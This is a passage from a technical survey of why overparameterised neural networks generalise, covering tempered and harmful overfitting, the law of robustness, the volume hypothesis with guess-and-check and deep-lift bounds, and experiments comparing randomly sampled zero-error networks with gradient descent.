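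These conditions can be hard to meet. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and the kth largest variance falls as 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. If the number of dimensions is finite but much larger than n, the strong variances can fall quickly, as long as every direction also has a small amount of extra variance, with a total that is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because even when a network is so wide that it is nearly linear in its weights, its features do not have the independent components the proof assumes.

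### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify learning methods by what happens to their test error on noisy data as the training set grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the level of guessing. It is tempered if the error settles between these two extremes.

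Kernel regression can fall into any of these categories, depending on the kernel's eigenvalues, which correspond to the variances λᵢ in linear regression. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α) with α above 1, a perfect fit has a limiting squared error of ασ². The noise in the new label accounts for σ² of this, so fitting the noise adds (α − 1)σ². For the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network on d-dimensional data, α is about 1 + 1/d, so the added error is about σ²/d, which is 100 per cent of σ² in one dimension and 10 per cent in ten. The overfitting is tempered in every fixed dimension but gets closer to benign as d grows. The calculation uses approximations from statistical physics, and its predictions matched experiments.

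Trained networks behaved similarly. Mallinar and colleagues trained wide convolutional networks to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, after flipping some of the training labels. With more data, the test error levelled off at a value that was higher when more labels were flipped. Across their classification experiments, this value rose by roughly one percentage point for each percentage point of label noise. Even when every input had the same correct label, networks trained to zero error on noisy labels failed to learn it fully.

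In a regression experiment, the test error first fell almost to the minimum, then rose as the network began to fit the noise, and finally settled at a higher level. Stopping training early avoided most of this increase. Noise therefore does some, but limited, harm to networks trained to zero error. If 1 per cent of the labels in a data set are wrong, a network can lose about one percentage point of accuracy and still predict very well. High accuracy on fairly clean benchmarks therefore does not require benign overfitting.

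### A tempered result for deep networks

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove that some deep networks show tempered overfitting. The networks have threshold units, weights of 0 or 1, binary inputs and at least 16 layers. A teacher network computes the true labels, and each label is then flipped with probability q. The theorem covers both the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and a larger network whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit them.

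If the flips are independent of the inputs, the expected test error approaches

2q(1 − q)

as n grows. With q = 10 per cent this is 18 per cent on noisy test labels, when the best possible error is 10. Measured against the true labels, the network is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same limiting error, because its prediction disagrees with a noisy test label when exactly one of the two labels involved is wrong.

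The proof depends on how much information the noise contains. A network can fit the data by combining a copy of the teacher with a part that stores which labels were flipped. Storing this takes about nH(q) bits, where H(q) is the entropy of a flip that occurs with probability q. When q is 10 per cent, H(q) is 0.47 bits. Harel and colleagues construct such a network with about nH(q) one-bit weights, plus lower-order terms. The earlier constructions with √n parameters would not work here, because their weights take more than n bits in total.

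The PAC argument for a finite class gives a first bound on the error. There are about 2^(nH(q)) networks of this size, and one with test error ε fits all n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The product of the two shrinks towards zero as n grows if ε is above 1 − 2^(−H(q)), which is 28 per cent for q = 10 per cent. This bound holds even if the wrong labels depend on the inputs. A more detailed argument gives the 18 per cent for independent flips.

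The theorem requires n to be much larger than d², which for 3,072 yes-or-no inputs means well over 9 million examples. For the random draws, the network must also be wider than order n^(3/4), which is about 3,300 units for 50,000 examples, before constants and logarithms. Sixteen layers of that width would have about as many units as there are examples, but the theorem's error term is small only with far fewer units than examples. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the depth and width requirements may be impractical for real data sets.

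### Why low-dimensional data are harder

In one dimension, every new input in the range of the data lies between two training inputs. If the model joins the training labels with straight lines, a wrong label affects every prediction between its neighbouring examples. More data bring the neighbours closer but also add wrong labels, so the affected share of the line stays the same. To overfit benignly, the function would need a narrow spike at each wrong label that quickly returns to the true value.

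Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove that smooth functions cannot fit noise harmlessly in any fixed dimension, for a certain range of smoothness measures. They measure roughness by a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function with the sizes of its derivatives. If a function fits the data perfectly and its norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, its excess error stays above a positive constant however much data there is.

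The proof first constructs a perfect fit from small bumps around the training inputs. The norm of this fit is an upper bound on the smallest norm a perfect fit can have. The proof then finds many noisy examples that are not too close to any other example. A fit with a limited norm must stay close to the wrong label throughout a small ball around each one. Each ball contains a share of the inputs of order 1/n, and there are about n balls, so their total effect does not vanish as n grows. Fits with much larger norms can have sharper spikes, so the theorem's lower bound is weaker for them.

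Most proofs of benign overfitting concern linear or kernel models. Almost all of those for networks require d to be well above n, as Karhadkar and colleagues point out. They cite a 2023 result by Kornowski and others for networks with one hidden layer, in a setting where the true label is the same for every input. There, overfitting is benign when d is at least of order n² ln n, but only tempered in one dimension. Ignoring constants, the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 would meet this condition for only about 30 examples. Results for linear classifiers have similar conditions. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025), the theorem for noisy labels requires the total variance of the inputs to exceed a multiple of n^(3/2).

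Other recent work partly supports this view. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) studies networks that train only their output weights. It finds that overparameterised models have the lowest test error when the noise is not too large. Yang and Li (2026), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space*, prove that gradient descent on a wide network with one hidden layer can learn from noisy data at the best possible rate. But they stop training early, so their theorem does not show that fitting the noise is harmless.

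### Why a smooth fit needs about nd parameters

A network needs only about n parameters to fit n real-valued labels, and Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason to want more. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant K, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. If the labels are noisy and a model with p parameters has a training error clearly below the noise level, then, for a fixed noise level and up to logarithmic factors, K must be at least of order

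√(nd/p).

A fit whose K stays bounded as n and d grow therefore needs about nd parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, this means about n units.

The proof uses another union bound. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as normal distributions and uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres do, which makes any function with a small K nearly constant over most of the inputs. Such a function cannot output both +1 and −1 often, so at least one of the two values has probability at most about e^(−d/K²). If both labels are common, the probability that one fixed function fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/K²). For N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A class with p bounded parameters behaves like a finite class with ln N of about p, so a fit is very unlikely unless K² is at least of order nd/p.

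If the CIFAR-10 training photographs met these assumptions with d = 3,072, nd would be about 154 million. The construction by Zhang and colleagues has 2n + d = 103,072 parameters, so its K would have to be at least about 39, ignoring constants and logarithms. But real images probably have fewer effective dimensions than pixels. For the digits in MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a smooth fit needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, accuracy on slightly altered digits jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

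Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes extensions to common classification losses and to inputs without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the same lower bound for some distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on capacity.

The theorem does not show that training finds a smooth fit, or that a smooth fit predicts well. To show that about nd parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of the right height around each training input, using n(d + 1) parameters. For well-separated inputs, the resulting function is smooth and fits every noisy label, but it outputs zero for any new input far from all the training inputs.

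## The view that most zero-error weights generalise

The volume hypothesis is that only a tiny share of a network's zero-error solutions predict badly on new data. If so, a training method needs no special preference for the good solutions, because nearly every solution it could reach is good. This would explain why networks generalise under so many different optimisers.

A procedure called guess and check defines exactly what share of zero-error weights generalise. It draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, such as a uniform one, and tests the network on the training examples. If the network gets any of them wrong, the procedure discards the weights and draws again. The volume hypothesis holds for a data set if this procedure rarely returns a network with a high test error.

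### Random weights favour simple functions

Part of the idea came from work on flat minima. In 2017 Wu and others used an "attack" data set, designed for the purpose, to push a standard network's test error from a few per cent to nearly 100. The error was closely correlated with the flatness of the solutions, and Wu and others conjectured that good solutions lie in much larger regions of weight space than bad ones. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis asked why the regions differ so much in size.

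One experiment used an untrained network with random weights, seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them. In ten billion random draws of the weights, some functions appeared over and over, whereas if every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), which is roughly 1 per cent for the most common. If the formula holds for every function, the rarest is 39 orders of magnitude less likely than the most common, although the sample could show only about ten of those orders of magnitude.

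Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings with repeated patterns. Every high-probability function had low complexity. This bias favours individual simple functions, but a typical random network need not be simple, because by the same formula about half of all draws give a function outside the 2⁶⁴ most common. Fitting the training data eliminates most functions, and each remaining simple function is far more likely than each remaining complex one.

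*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of how a uniform distribution can produce such a bias. Suppose every program is a string of 1,000 bits, and the computer ignores whatever follows the first end marker. A program that needs only 20 bits, including the marker, works the same whatever the other 980 bits are. A random string therefore computes its function with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A program that needs all 1,000 bits has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The short program is more likely because many more strings compute its function. This advantage would disappear if we drew from a list that contained each valid program once, so the bias depends on how the parameters encode the functions.

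A bias towards simple functions helps only if the true function is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their small network's test error rose with the complexity of the target function, and that the network did badly on random targets. To apply their results to trained networks in general, they assumed that stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error weights almost uniformly. Mingard and colleagues examined this assumption in 2021 and 2025. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) describe that work as evidence that the bias of random weights accounts for a significant part of the bias seen in training.

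### The guess-and-check lemma

Let q be the probability that random weights give the right label for every input that can occur. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that guess and check needs only about ln(1/q)/ε examples, however many functions the network can compute.

Their proof reuses the PAC bound for a finite class. Imagine drawing the whole sequence of random networks h₁, h₂, h₃, … before collecting any data. Guess and check then returns the first network in the sequence that fits. The probability that none of the first T networks computes the true function is

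(1 − q)^T ≤ e^(−qT),

which is at most δ/2 when T = ln(2/δ)/q. A network that computes the true function fits every possible training set, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the procedure stops within T tries.

Those T networks form a finite class that does not depend on the data. The finite-class bound therefore applies to them. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every one of them that fits all n examples has a test error of at most ε, provided that n ≥ (ln T + ln(2/δ))/ε. Substituting for T gives

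n ≥ (ln(1/q) + ln(2/δ) + ln ln(2/δ)) / ε,

and the two chances of failure add up to at most δ. Buzaglo and colleagues replace the last two terms with the simpler 3 ln(2/δ), which also covers the rounding of T to a whole number.

If q is one in a million, about 190 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A class of a million functions needs almost as many, 169. The network may be able to compute far more functions, but guess and check compares only a few million of them with the data, so only those can fit by luck.

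The lemma also limits the share of bad solutions on a single data set. With δ² in place of δ, the average share across data sets is at most δ². The share can then exceed δ on at most a fraction δ of data sets, since otherwise the average would exceed δ². This version requires (ln(1/q) + 6 ln(2/δ))/ε examples.

PAC-Bayes bounds give a similar result for the average test error of the zero-error weights, whose distribution has a divergence from the prior of at most ln(1/q). By the lemma, a single random draw of these weights almost always has low test error too.

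### Why a narrow teacher makes q large

The lemma is useful only if ln(1/q) is much smaller than the number of parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues use a counting argument to show that this holds when a narrow teacher network computes the true function exactly.

Take a network with one hidden layer of width m and no biases, and let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The teacher has width m* and uses the same Q values. The wide network computes the teacher's function if m* of its units copy the teacher's units and all the others have an output weight of zero. Copying fixes dm* input weights and m* output weights, and switching off the unused units fixes the other m − m* output weights. The input weights of the unused units can take any values, because nothing those units compute reaches the output. So dm* + m weights have to take particular values, and

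ln(1/q) ≤ (dm* + m) ln Q.

With 100 inputs, 10 teacher units, 10,000 units in the wide network and 16 possible values for each weight, this is 11,000 × ln 16, or about 30,500. The wide network has 1,010,000 weights, so the logarithm of the number of possible weight settings is about 2.8 million. Counting every choice of which units copy the teacher would lower the 30,500 by at most 92.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the same teacher gives these requirements at other widths:

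| Width m | Parameters | Examples for guess and check | Examples by the finite-class bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 31,000 | 280,000 |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 56,000 | 2.8 million |
| 10,000 | 1.01 million | 305,000 | 28 million |
| 100,000 | 10.1 million | 2.8 million | 280 million |

At widths of 1,000 and above, the PAC guarantee requires fewer examples than the network has parameters. It therefore applies to an overparameterised network at zero training error, without penalising the weights or assuming anything about an optimiser. At width 10,000, fewer than 900 further examples would bring the share of bad solutions below one in a million, on all but one in a million data sets. The guarantee does not cover randomly assigned labels, because they have no narrow teacher.

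But the number of examples required still grows with width. Extra units add little to it until m reaches about dm*, which is 1,000 here. After that, each doubling of the width nearly doubles the number of examples, as it does under the finite-class bound. The reduction relative to that bound levels off at a factor of about d + 1, because each unused unit has d free weights and one that must be zero. For the mango network, which has two inputs, the factor would be only three.

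The count is different in a network with several hidden layers of width m, because each copying unit must ignore all the unused units in the layer below. This requires m* × m weights per layer to take particular values. For m* = 10 and m = 1,000 that is 10,000, compared with 100 weights per layer in the teacher and a million in the wide network. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number by giving each unit an adjustable scale, as batch normalisation does. Setting these two parameters, a unit's scale and bias, to zero switches it off, so the count falls to about m*² + 2m, or 2,100.

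### Whether a narrow teacher exists

The counting argument assumes a teacher with no errors. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that no known network has zero test error, even on MNIST, so the size of the teacher is unknown for real data sets. They instead calculated how small it would have to be for the bound to match the test error of a trained network. For ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights, the bound would match the network's test error of about 30 per cent on ImageNet if a teacher existed with one-eighth as many channels (the convolutional counterpart of units) in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For the larger ResNet-50 and an error of 25 per cent, the teacher could have about 159,000 parameters. Networks of this size can compute complicated functions, but training may fail to find such a teacher even if it exists, because small networks are harder to train.

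The lemma also extends to a teacher that makes some errors. In that case, guess and check stops once the training error falls below a threshold, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Deep lifts: the same argument for real-valued weights

If weights can be any real numbers, the chance of copying a teacher exactly is zero, and so is q. Buzaglo and colleagues handle this case only for two-layer networks, by assuming a minimum angle between the data and the teacher's boundaries. Madhow and Wang remove the restriction on depth. They draw each weight and bias of a ReLU network of width m and depth L uniformly from −M to M. The network fits an example if its output is within a tolerance τ of the label, and its test error is the probability that its output on a new input differs from the true value by more than τ. The teacher has width m* and depth L*, and its output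 is always within τ/2 of the true value.

A deep lift is a large network built around the teacher. First, extra layers that pass values along unchanged bring the teacher up to depth L. Then, in each layer of the large network, m* units imitate the teacher and the rest stay switched off. A spare unit gets a bias close to −M and very small weights from the imitating units, so its total is negative and its output is exactly zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any values. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with m* = 10, there are a million weights:

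- 100 connect imitating units and must be close to the teacher's values;
- 9,900 lead from imitating units to spare ones and must be small;
- 990,000 lead out of spare units and are free.

Counting biases, about 11,000 parameters per layer must each lie in a short interval instead of taking a single value. If an interval has length ρ, a random weight lands in it with probability ρ/(2M), so 2M/ρ replaces Q.

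The interval can be short, but its length must be positive, and Madhow and Wang need a stability condition to ensure this. The teacher is stable with constant K if changing all its parameters by up to a small amount ρ changes its output by at most Kρ on every input, while the values inside the network stay bounded. With ρ = τ/(2K), the imitation differs from the teacher by at most τ/2. The teacher is within τ/2 of the truth, so every deep lift fits every example.

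The rest of the proof compares two volumes. Let v be the fraction of all weight settings that are deep lifts of the teacher. All of these fit the data, so at least a fraction v of the settings fit. A setting with a test error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−εn), so on average at most a fraction e^(−εn) of all settings are bad and fit anyway. The probability that a random zero-error network is bad is therefore at most

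e^(−εn) / v,

which falls below δ once n reaches (ln(1/v) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Since v requires about m*m restricted parameters in each of L layers, ln(1/v) is about m*mL × ln(2M/ρ).

Small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so K may be exponential in the teacher's depth, which makes ln(2M/ρ) proportional to L*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is then at most of order

m*L*mL / n,

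up to logarithms and a constant that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Take m = 1,000, L = 10, m* = 10 and L* = 3. The numerator is 300,000, while the network has about 10 million parameters and a VC dimension that could be of order 100 million. As before, the bound grows with the width, but more slowly than the parameter count, which grows with its square.

The factor L* is a worst case, and Madhow and Wang give an example in which K grows only linearly with the teacher's depth, so its logarithm barely matters. The guarantee also holds for whichever suitable teacher gives the lowest bound, so any theorem about approximating functions with small networks implies a theorem about generalisation. For a function of d inputs with β bounded derivatives, the bound is of order mLτ^(−d/β)/n. The factor τ^(−d/β) is 100 when d = β = 2 and τ = 0.01, but 10¹⁰⁰ with 100 inputs and the same β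 and τ. When there are many inputs, smoothness alone therefore does not make a teacher small enough to be useful, and real data would need some further structure.

### When some labels are wrong

The argument so far fails when labels are noisy, because a teacher that computes the true function no longer fits the training data. Madhow and Wang let an adversary see the inputs and change up to k labels by a bounded amount. The network must fit all the labels, including the changed ones, but its test error is still measured against the true function.

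They repair the argument by building a larger teacher. Alongside the original one runs a memory that adds a correction at each false label. Each correction is a narrow bump along the first input coordinate, made from four ReLU units, and the memory handles about k/L of the labels in each layer. For 1,000 false labels, ten layers and one output, it needs 404 extra units per layer. If the first coordinate is reasonably spread out, the bumps can be so narrow that with high probability no other training example falls inside one. The combined network then fits the data, and it has its own deep lifts. The test error of a random zero-error network is therefore at most of order

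mL*(m*L + k) / n,

again up to logarithms. A random zero-error network need not contain anything like this memory, which serves only to show that enough of the weight space fits the data.

The bumps require a very wide range of weights. For 50,000 examples whose first coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, corrections of size 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, M has to be at least about 150 billion. This adds little to the bound, because M appears only inside a logarithm, but a uniform distribution over such a range is very different from the one normally used to initialise weights for training.

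The effect of the noise vanishes if the number of false labels stays small compared with n/(mL*), but not if a fixed proportion of the labels is false. In that case the bound multiplies the proportion by the width, so when 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, a width of 100 is enough to make the bound vacuous, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Madhow and Wang compare this case to tempered overfitting, in which noise does limited harm. But their result requires the depth to grow in proportion to n, and it holds only over a range of sample sizes because the logarithmic factor eventually makes the bound grow indefinitely. Harel and colleagues proved a much more informative limit for networks with weights of 0 or 1 and independent label flips.

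The same memory lets the proof cover some functions that no network can match everywhere. For example, a ReLU network's output is continuous, so it cannot exactly match a label that jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. A teacher with two units can replace the jump with a ramp steep enough that only about one input in n falls on it, and the proof treats any training examples on the ramp as falsely labelled. Under mild conditions on the inputs, the resulting error is of order mL/n.

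### Teacher size as a measure of data complexity

If the teacher's size determines how many examples guess and check needs, it also measures how complex the data are. Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, make this precise without assuming a perfect teacher. They define C(ε) as the size of the smallest network with a test error of at most ε. A data source is complex if C(ε) rises steeply as ε falls.

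Their theorem replaces guess and check with a softer rule, the Gibbs posterior, which draws weights with probability proportional to

(prior probability) × e^(−β × training error).

A larger β favours a better fit, and as β grows without limit the rule becomes guess and check. For a suitable β, the test error is with high probability at most of order

(teacher's test error) + √[(teacher's parameters × ln Q + ln(1/δ)) / n],

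for every possible teacher at once. A larger teacher reduces the first term and increases the second, so the best teacher to use depends on the amount of data.

A sharper version shows how the error should fall with more data. Up to constants, the error is at most the minimum over ε of ε + √(εC(ε)/n). The two terms balance when ε = C(ε)/n, so if C(ε) grows as ε^(−a), the error falls as n^(−1/(a+1)). Halving the error takes four times as much data for a = 1 and 32 times as much for a = 4. These are power laws, like the scaling laws that researchers have measured for trained networks.

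Dziugaite and Roy also use measured error to put a lower limit on a benchmark's complexity. If the error falls more slowly than n^(−1/(a+1)), then C(ε) must grow faster than ε^(−a). This assumes that trained networks do at least as well as the sampled networks the theorem covers. If they do worse, error could fall slowly because of the optimiser rather than the data.

A perfect teacher of fixed size would make the error fall as 1/n, which is faster than in measured scaling laws. In slides on the paper, Dziugaite and Roy criticise the original result for this mismatch and for not explaining how networks perform as their size grows without limit. They also doubt that random sampling is a good model of training.

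### From sampling to training

Guess and check is not a practical way to train a network. In the example with 10,000 units, the guaranteed chance of success on each try is about one in 10¹³²⁴⁵. Buzaglo and colleagues note that experiments with it have been impossible beyond a few dozen training examples. The Gibbs posterior is somewhat closer to ordinary practice, since gradient descent with the right amount of added noise converges to a distribution of this form if it runs for long enough on a smooth loss.

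Ordinary gradient descent need not find solutions in proportion to their volume. It starts near particular weights and follows the slope of the loss, so it could repeatedly reach a region that random draws almost never hit. Solutions in that region might generalise better or worse than average. Madhow and Wang cite work on matrix factorisation in which gradient methods beat random sampling. When a narrow teacher exists and there are enough examples, a method that fits the data but predicts badly must strongly favour an exponentially small part of the zero-error weights. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical training methods do that.

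## Whether gradient descent does better than random sampling

If the volume hypothesis is right, a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data should predict new examples about as well as one trained by gradient descent. If networks generalise because of gradient descent's implicit bias, the random network should do much worse. Random networks might also do much better than chance but still worse than trained ones, in which case the architecture and the training method would each explain part of why networks generalise. Guess and check can test this directly, but only on very small data sets.

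### How fast the chance of a fit falls

Labelling 32 examples by coin toss gets them all right about once in 4.3 billion tries. Random networks can fit real data more often than that. If all the random networks that fit the first n examples classify new examples with an average accuracy of 83 per cent, then on average 83 per cent of them also fit example n + 1. Each new example therefore multiplies the chance that a random network fits them all, on average, by the test accuracy that guess and check has reached so far.

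At 83 per cent accuracy, one more example raises the number of draws needed by only a fifth. But accuracy starts near 50 per cent with two classes and near 10 per cent with ten, so the first examples raise it by much more. In one of the ten-class experiments described below, random solutions had a test accuracy of 28.5 per cent with 30 training examples, 66.6 per cent with 300 and 75.0 per cent with 600. Interpolating between these figures puts the chance that a random draw fits every example at no more than roughly 10⁻²² for 30 examples and 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for 600. At a billion draws a second, fitting the 30 examples would take about 300,000 years.

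### Experiments with up to 32 examples

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared stochastic gradient descent with guess and check, which draws each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and keeps the networks that fit the training set. The experiments used two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2 to 32 training examples, and a LeNet with more than 10,000 parameters. Bad solutions existed, since the network could fit the training set while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Yet the networks found by guess and check had test accuracy close to that of networks trained by gradient descent, and much better than that of linear models.

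Chiang and colleagues also tried larger samples and more classes, using searches that need no gradients. One search changes a single weight at a time, and another tries random changes near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as gradient descent. They acknowledged that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that moves step by step does not necessarily find solutions in proportion to their volume.

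Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, reproduced the guess-and-check result using squared error instead of the usual loss, but could not reproduce it with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. They therefore attribute the result to how weights encode functions, and consider "loss landscapes" a slightly misleading name for the cause.

Chiang and colleagues found that random sampling did about as well as gradient descent, but this result depended on how they compared the networks. Scaling up the weights of a network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing any prediction, so they normalised the weights of each layer before calculating the loss. They then compared random and trained networks with similar normalised losses. They acknowledge in their slides that gradient descent would do far better if they did not match the networks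 by loss, because most random solutions have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem with the starting weights. They collected 2,000 LeNets trained by gradient descent and 2,000 found by guess and check, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent.

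Changing the scale of the weights did not help guess and check, because scale does not affect which class a ReLU network predicts. Gradient descent is sensitive to scale because large weights produce large outputs. With large outputs, the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as every example is on the right side of the boundary, so training almost stops while the boundary is still near some of the training images.

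Guessing would score about 50 per cent on this task. Random solutions scored 33 percentage points higher, and properly initialised gradient descent added another 13 or 14. This looks like the in-between outcome, with the architecture accounting for most of the improvement over guessing.

Peleg and Hein also took 500 networks that guess and check had found and trained them further. The networks' average test accuracy rose from 82.5 to 95 per cent. They all had zero training error before the extra training, so the improvement came from moving to other zero-error solutions. The solutions gradient descent tends to reach therefore occupy only a small part of the zero-error volume, at least with 16 examples.

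Chiang and colleagues had reported that random solutions improve with width. Peleg and Hein attributed this to the normalisation, which divides the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. That product can grow with width even when the function gets no steeper. When they divided instead by the steepest slope of the output found at any training or test image, accuracy fell with width among random networks with the same normalised loss. Because the choice of normalisation can reverse the result, they based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which does not require normalisation.

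For MNIST they varied LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters. Even the smallest version could fit any labelling of the training sets they used. Test accuracy improved with width under gradient descent but stayed about the same under guess and check, apart from a slight gain among the narrower networks on CIFAR-10. The chance that a randomly sampled network fit the training data also barely changed, as expected from its link with test accuracy. Fully connected networks and a small residual network behaved the same way.

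The narrowest network does have good solutions, since gradient descent found some when it had 400 training examples. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, propose that training on a smaller set misses such solutions because they take up little volume compared with the other solutions that fit that set.

Extra depth made guess and check worse, while gradient descent got worse or stayed the same. Random draws also fitted the data less often in deeper networks. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and do not claim it would persist with more data.

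### Estimating the distribution of solutions

With more data, random draws rarely reach zero error, so researchers need another way to find out how zero-error solutions are distributed. Physicists have methods for a similar problem, estimating how many arrangements of a system have a given energy when some energies are extremely rare. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) applied one of these methods to a small, fully connected network and a data set of spirals. The typical zero-error network had very high test accuracy, and accuracy increased with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein later found with images.

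In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulation methods from molecular physics on four kinds of task to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common test performance was usually at least as good as that of stochastic gradient descent. In one example, random solutions lost this advantage once the network was wide enough.

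In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested that the experiments gave different results because they used different amounts of data. They tested this on ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training examples, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or +1. The base network had 75,958 weights, with one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. A wider version had 128 hidden units, and a deeper one had a second convolutional layer.

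The base network has 2^75,958 possible weight settings. Imagine sorting all of them into cells, each for one combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. The Wang–Landau method estimates the relative number of settings in each cell as follows:

1. Start from some network, and set the estimate for every cell to 1.
2. Flip a few weights at random, and calculate the training and test accuracy of the result.
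3. Divide the estimate for the current cell by the estimate for the new one. Accept the flips with that probability, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for whichever cell the network is now in by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72, and record a visit to that cell.
5. Repeat until all cells have had roughly equal numbers of visits. Then clear the visit counts, replace f by its square root and carry on.

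Random flips tend to lead into cells that contain many networks, but each visit raises a cell's estimate and makes another visit less likely. If one cell contains a million times as many networks as another, visits even out only once its estimate is about a million times as high. The early rounds quickly give rough estimates, and the later ones refine them. Pakman and colleagues stopped when f was below 1.00001.

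They ran four or six searches at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy, let them exchange networks, and combined the results. To save time, they included only networks with at most five training errors and mapped a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. The longest run still took 645 hours, or 27 days. For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which applies gradient steps to real-valued weights but uses only their signs in the network.

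On MNIST, the test accuracies were:

| Network | Training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | Small-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Base | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Base | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Wider | 30 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| Wider | 300 | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Wider | 600 | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
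| Deeper | 30 | 29.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% |
| Deeper | 300 | 70.5% | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| Deeper | 600 | 72.9% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

As the number of examples grew, the gap between random sampling and full-batch gradient descent fell from 30 to 13.5 points for the base network and from 29 to 12 for the wider one. For the deeper network, the gap instead rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600, but this may be chance, because its full-batch results varied by about five points between runs. On Fashion-MNIST, the full-batch gap shrank with each increase in the number of examples for all three networks. The small-batch gap rose between 300 and 600 examples by about a point for the base network and by less than a point for the deeper one.

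Some of this narrowing is inevitable as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy, and the ratio of their error rates doesn't always fall with more data. With the base network on MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. The ratio did fall against small-batch training, from 1.6 to 1.4, and against full-batch training on Fashion-MNIST, from 1.7 to 1.4. The error ratios are therefore weaker evidence than the percentage-point gaps that gradient descent's advantage fades with more data. Random sampling with 600 MNIST examples also did worse than full-batch gradient descent with 300.

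Pakman and colleagues found that the distribution of solutions over test accuracy peaks more sharply as data are added, so a random solution's accuracy is almost always close to the peak. Gradient descent reached 88.5 per cent with the base network, which is outside the range they mapped. Since the density of solutions drops quickly on either side of the peak, solutions that good are probably very rare even with 600 examples.

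The amount of data may not fully explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. More data generally narrowed gradient descent's lead, but with 600 examples gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead in every comparison, whereas Yang and colleagues often found that random solutions did as well or better. Yang and colleagues also selected for low training loss, which may favour larger margins than selecting for zero error alone.

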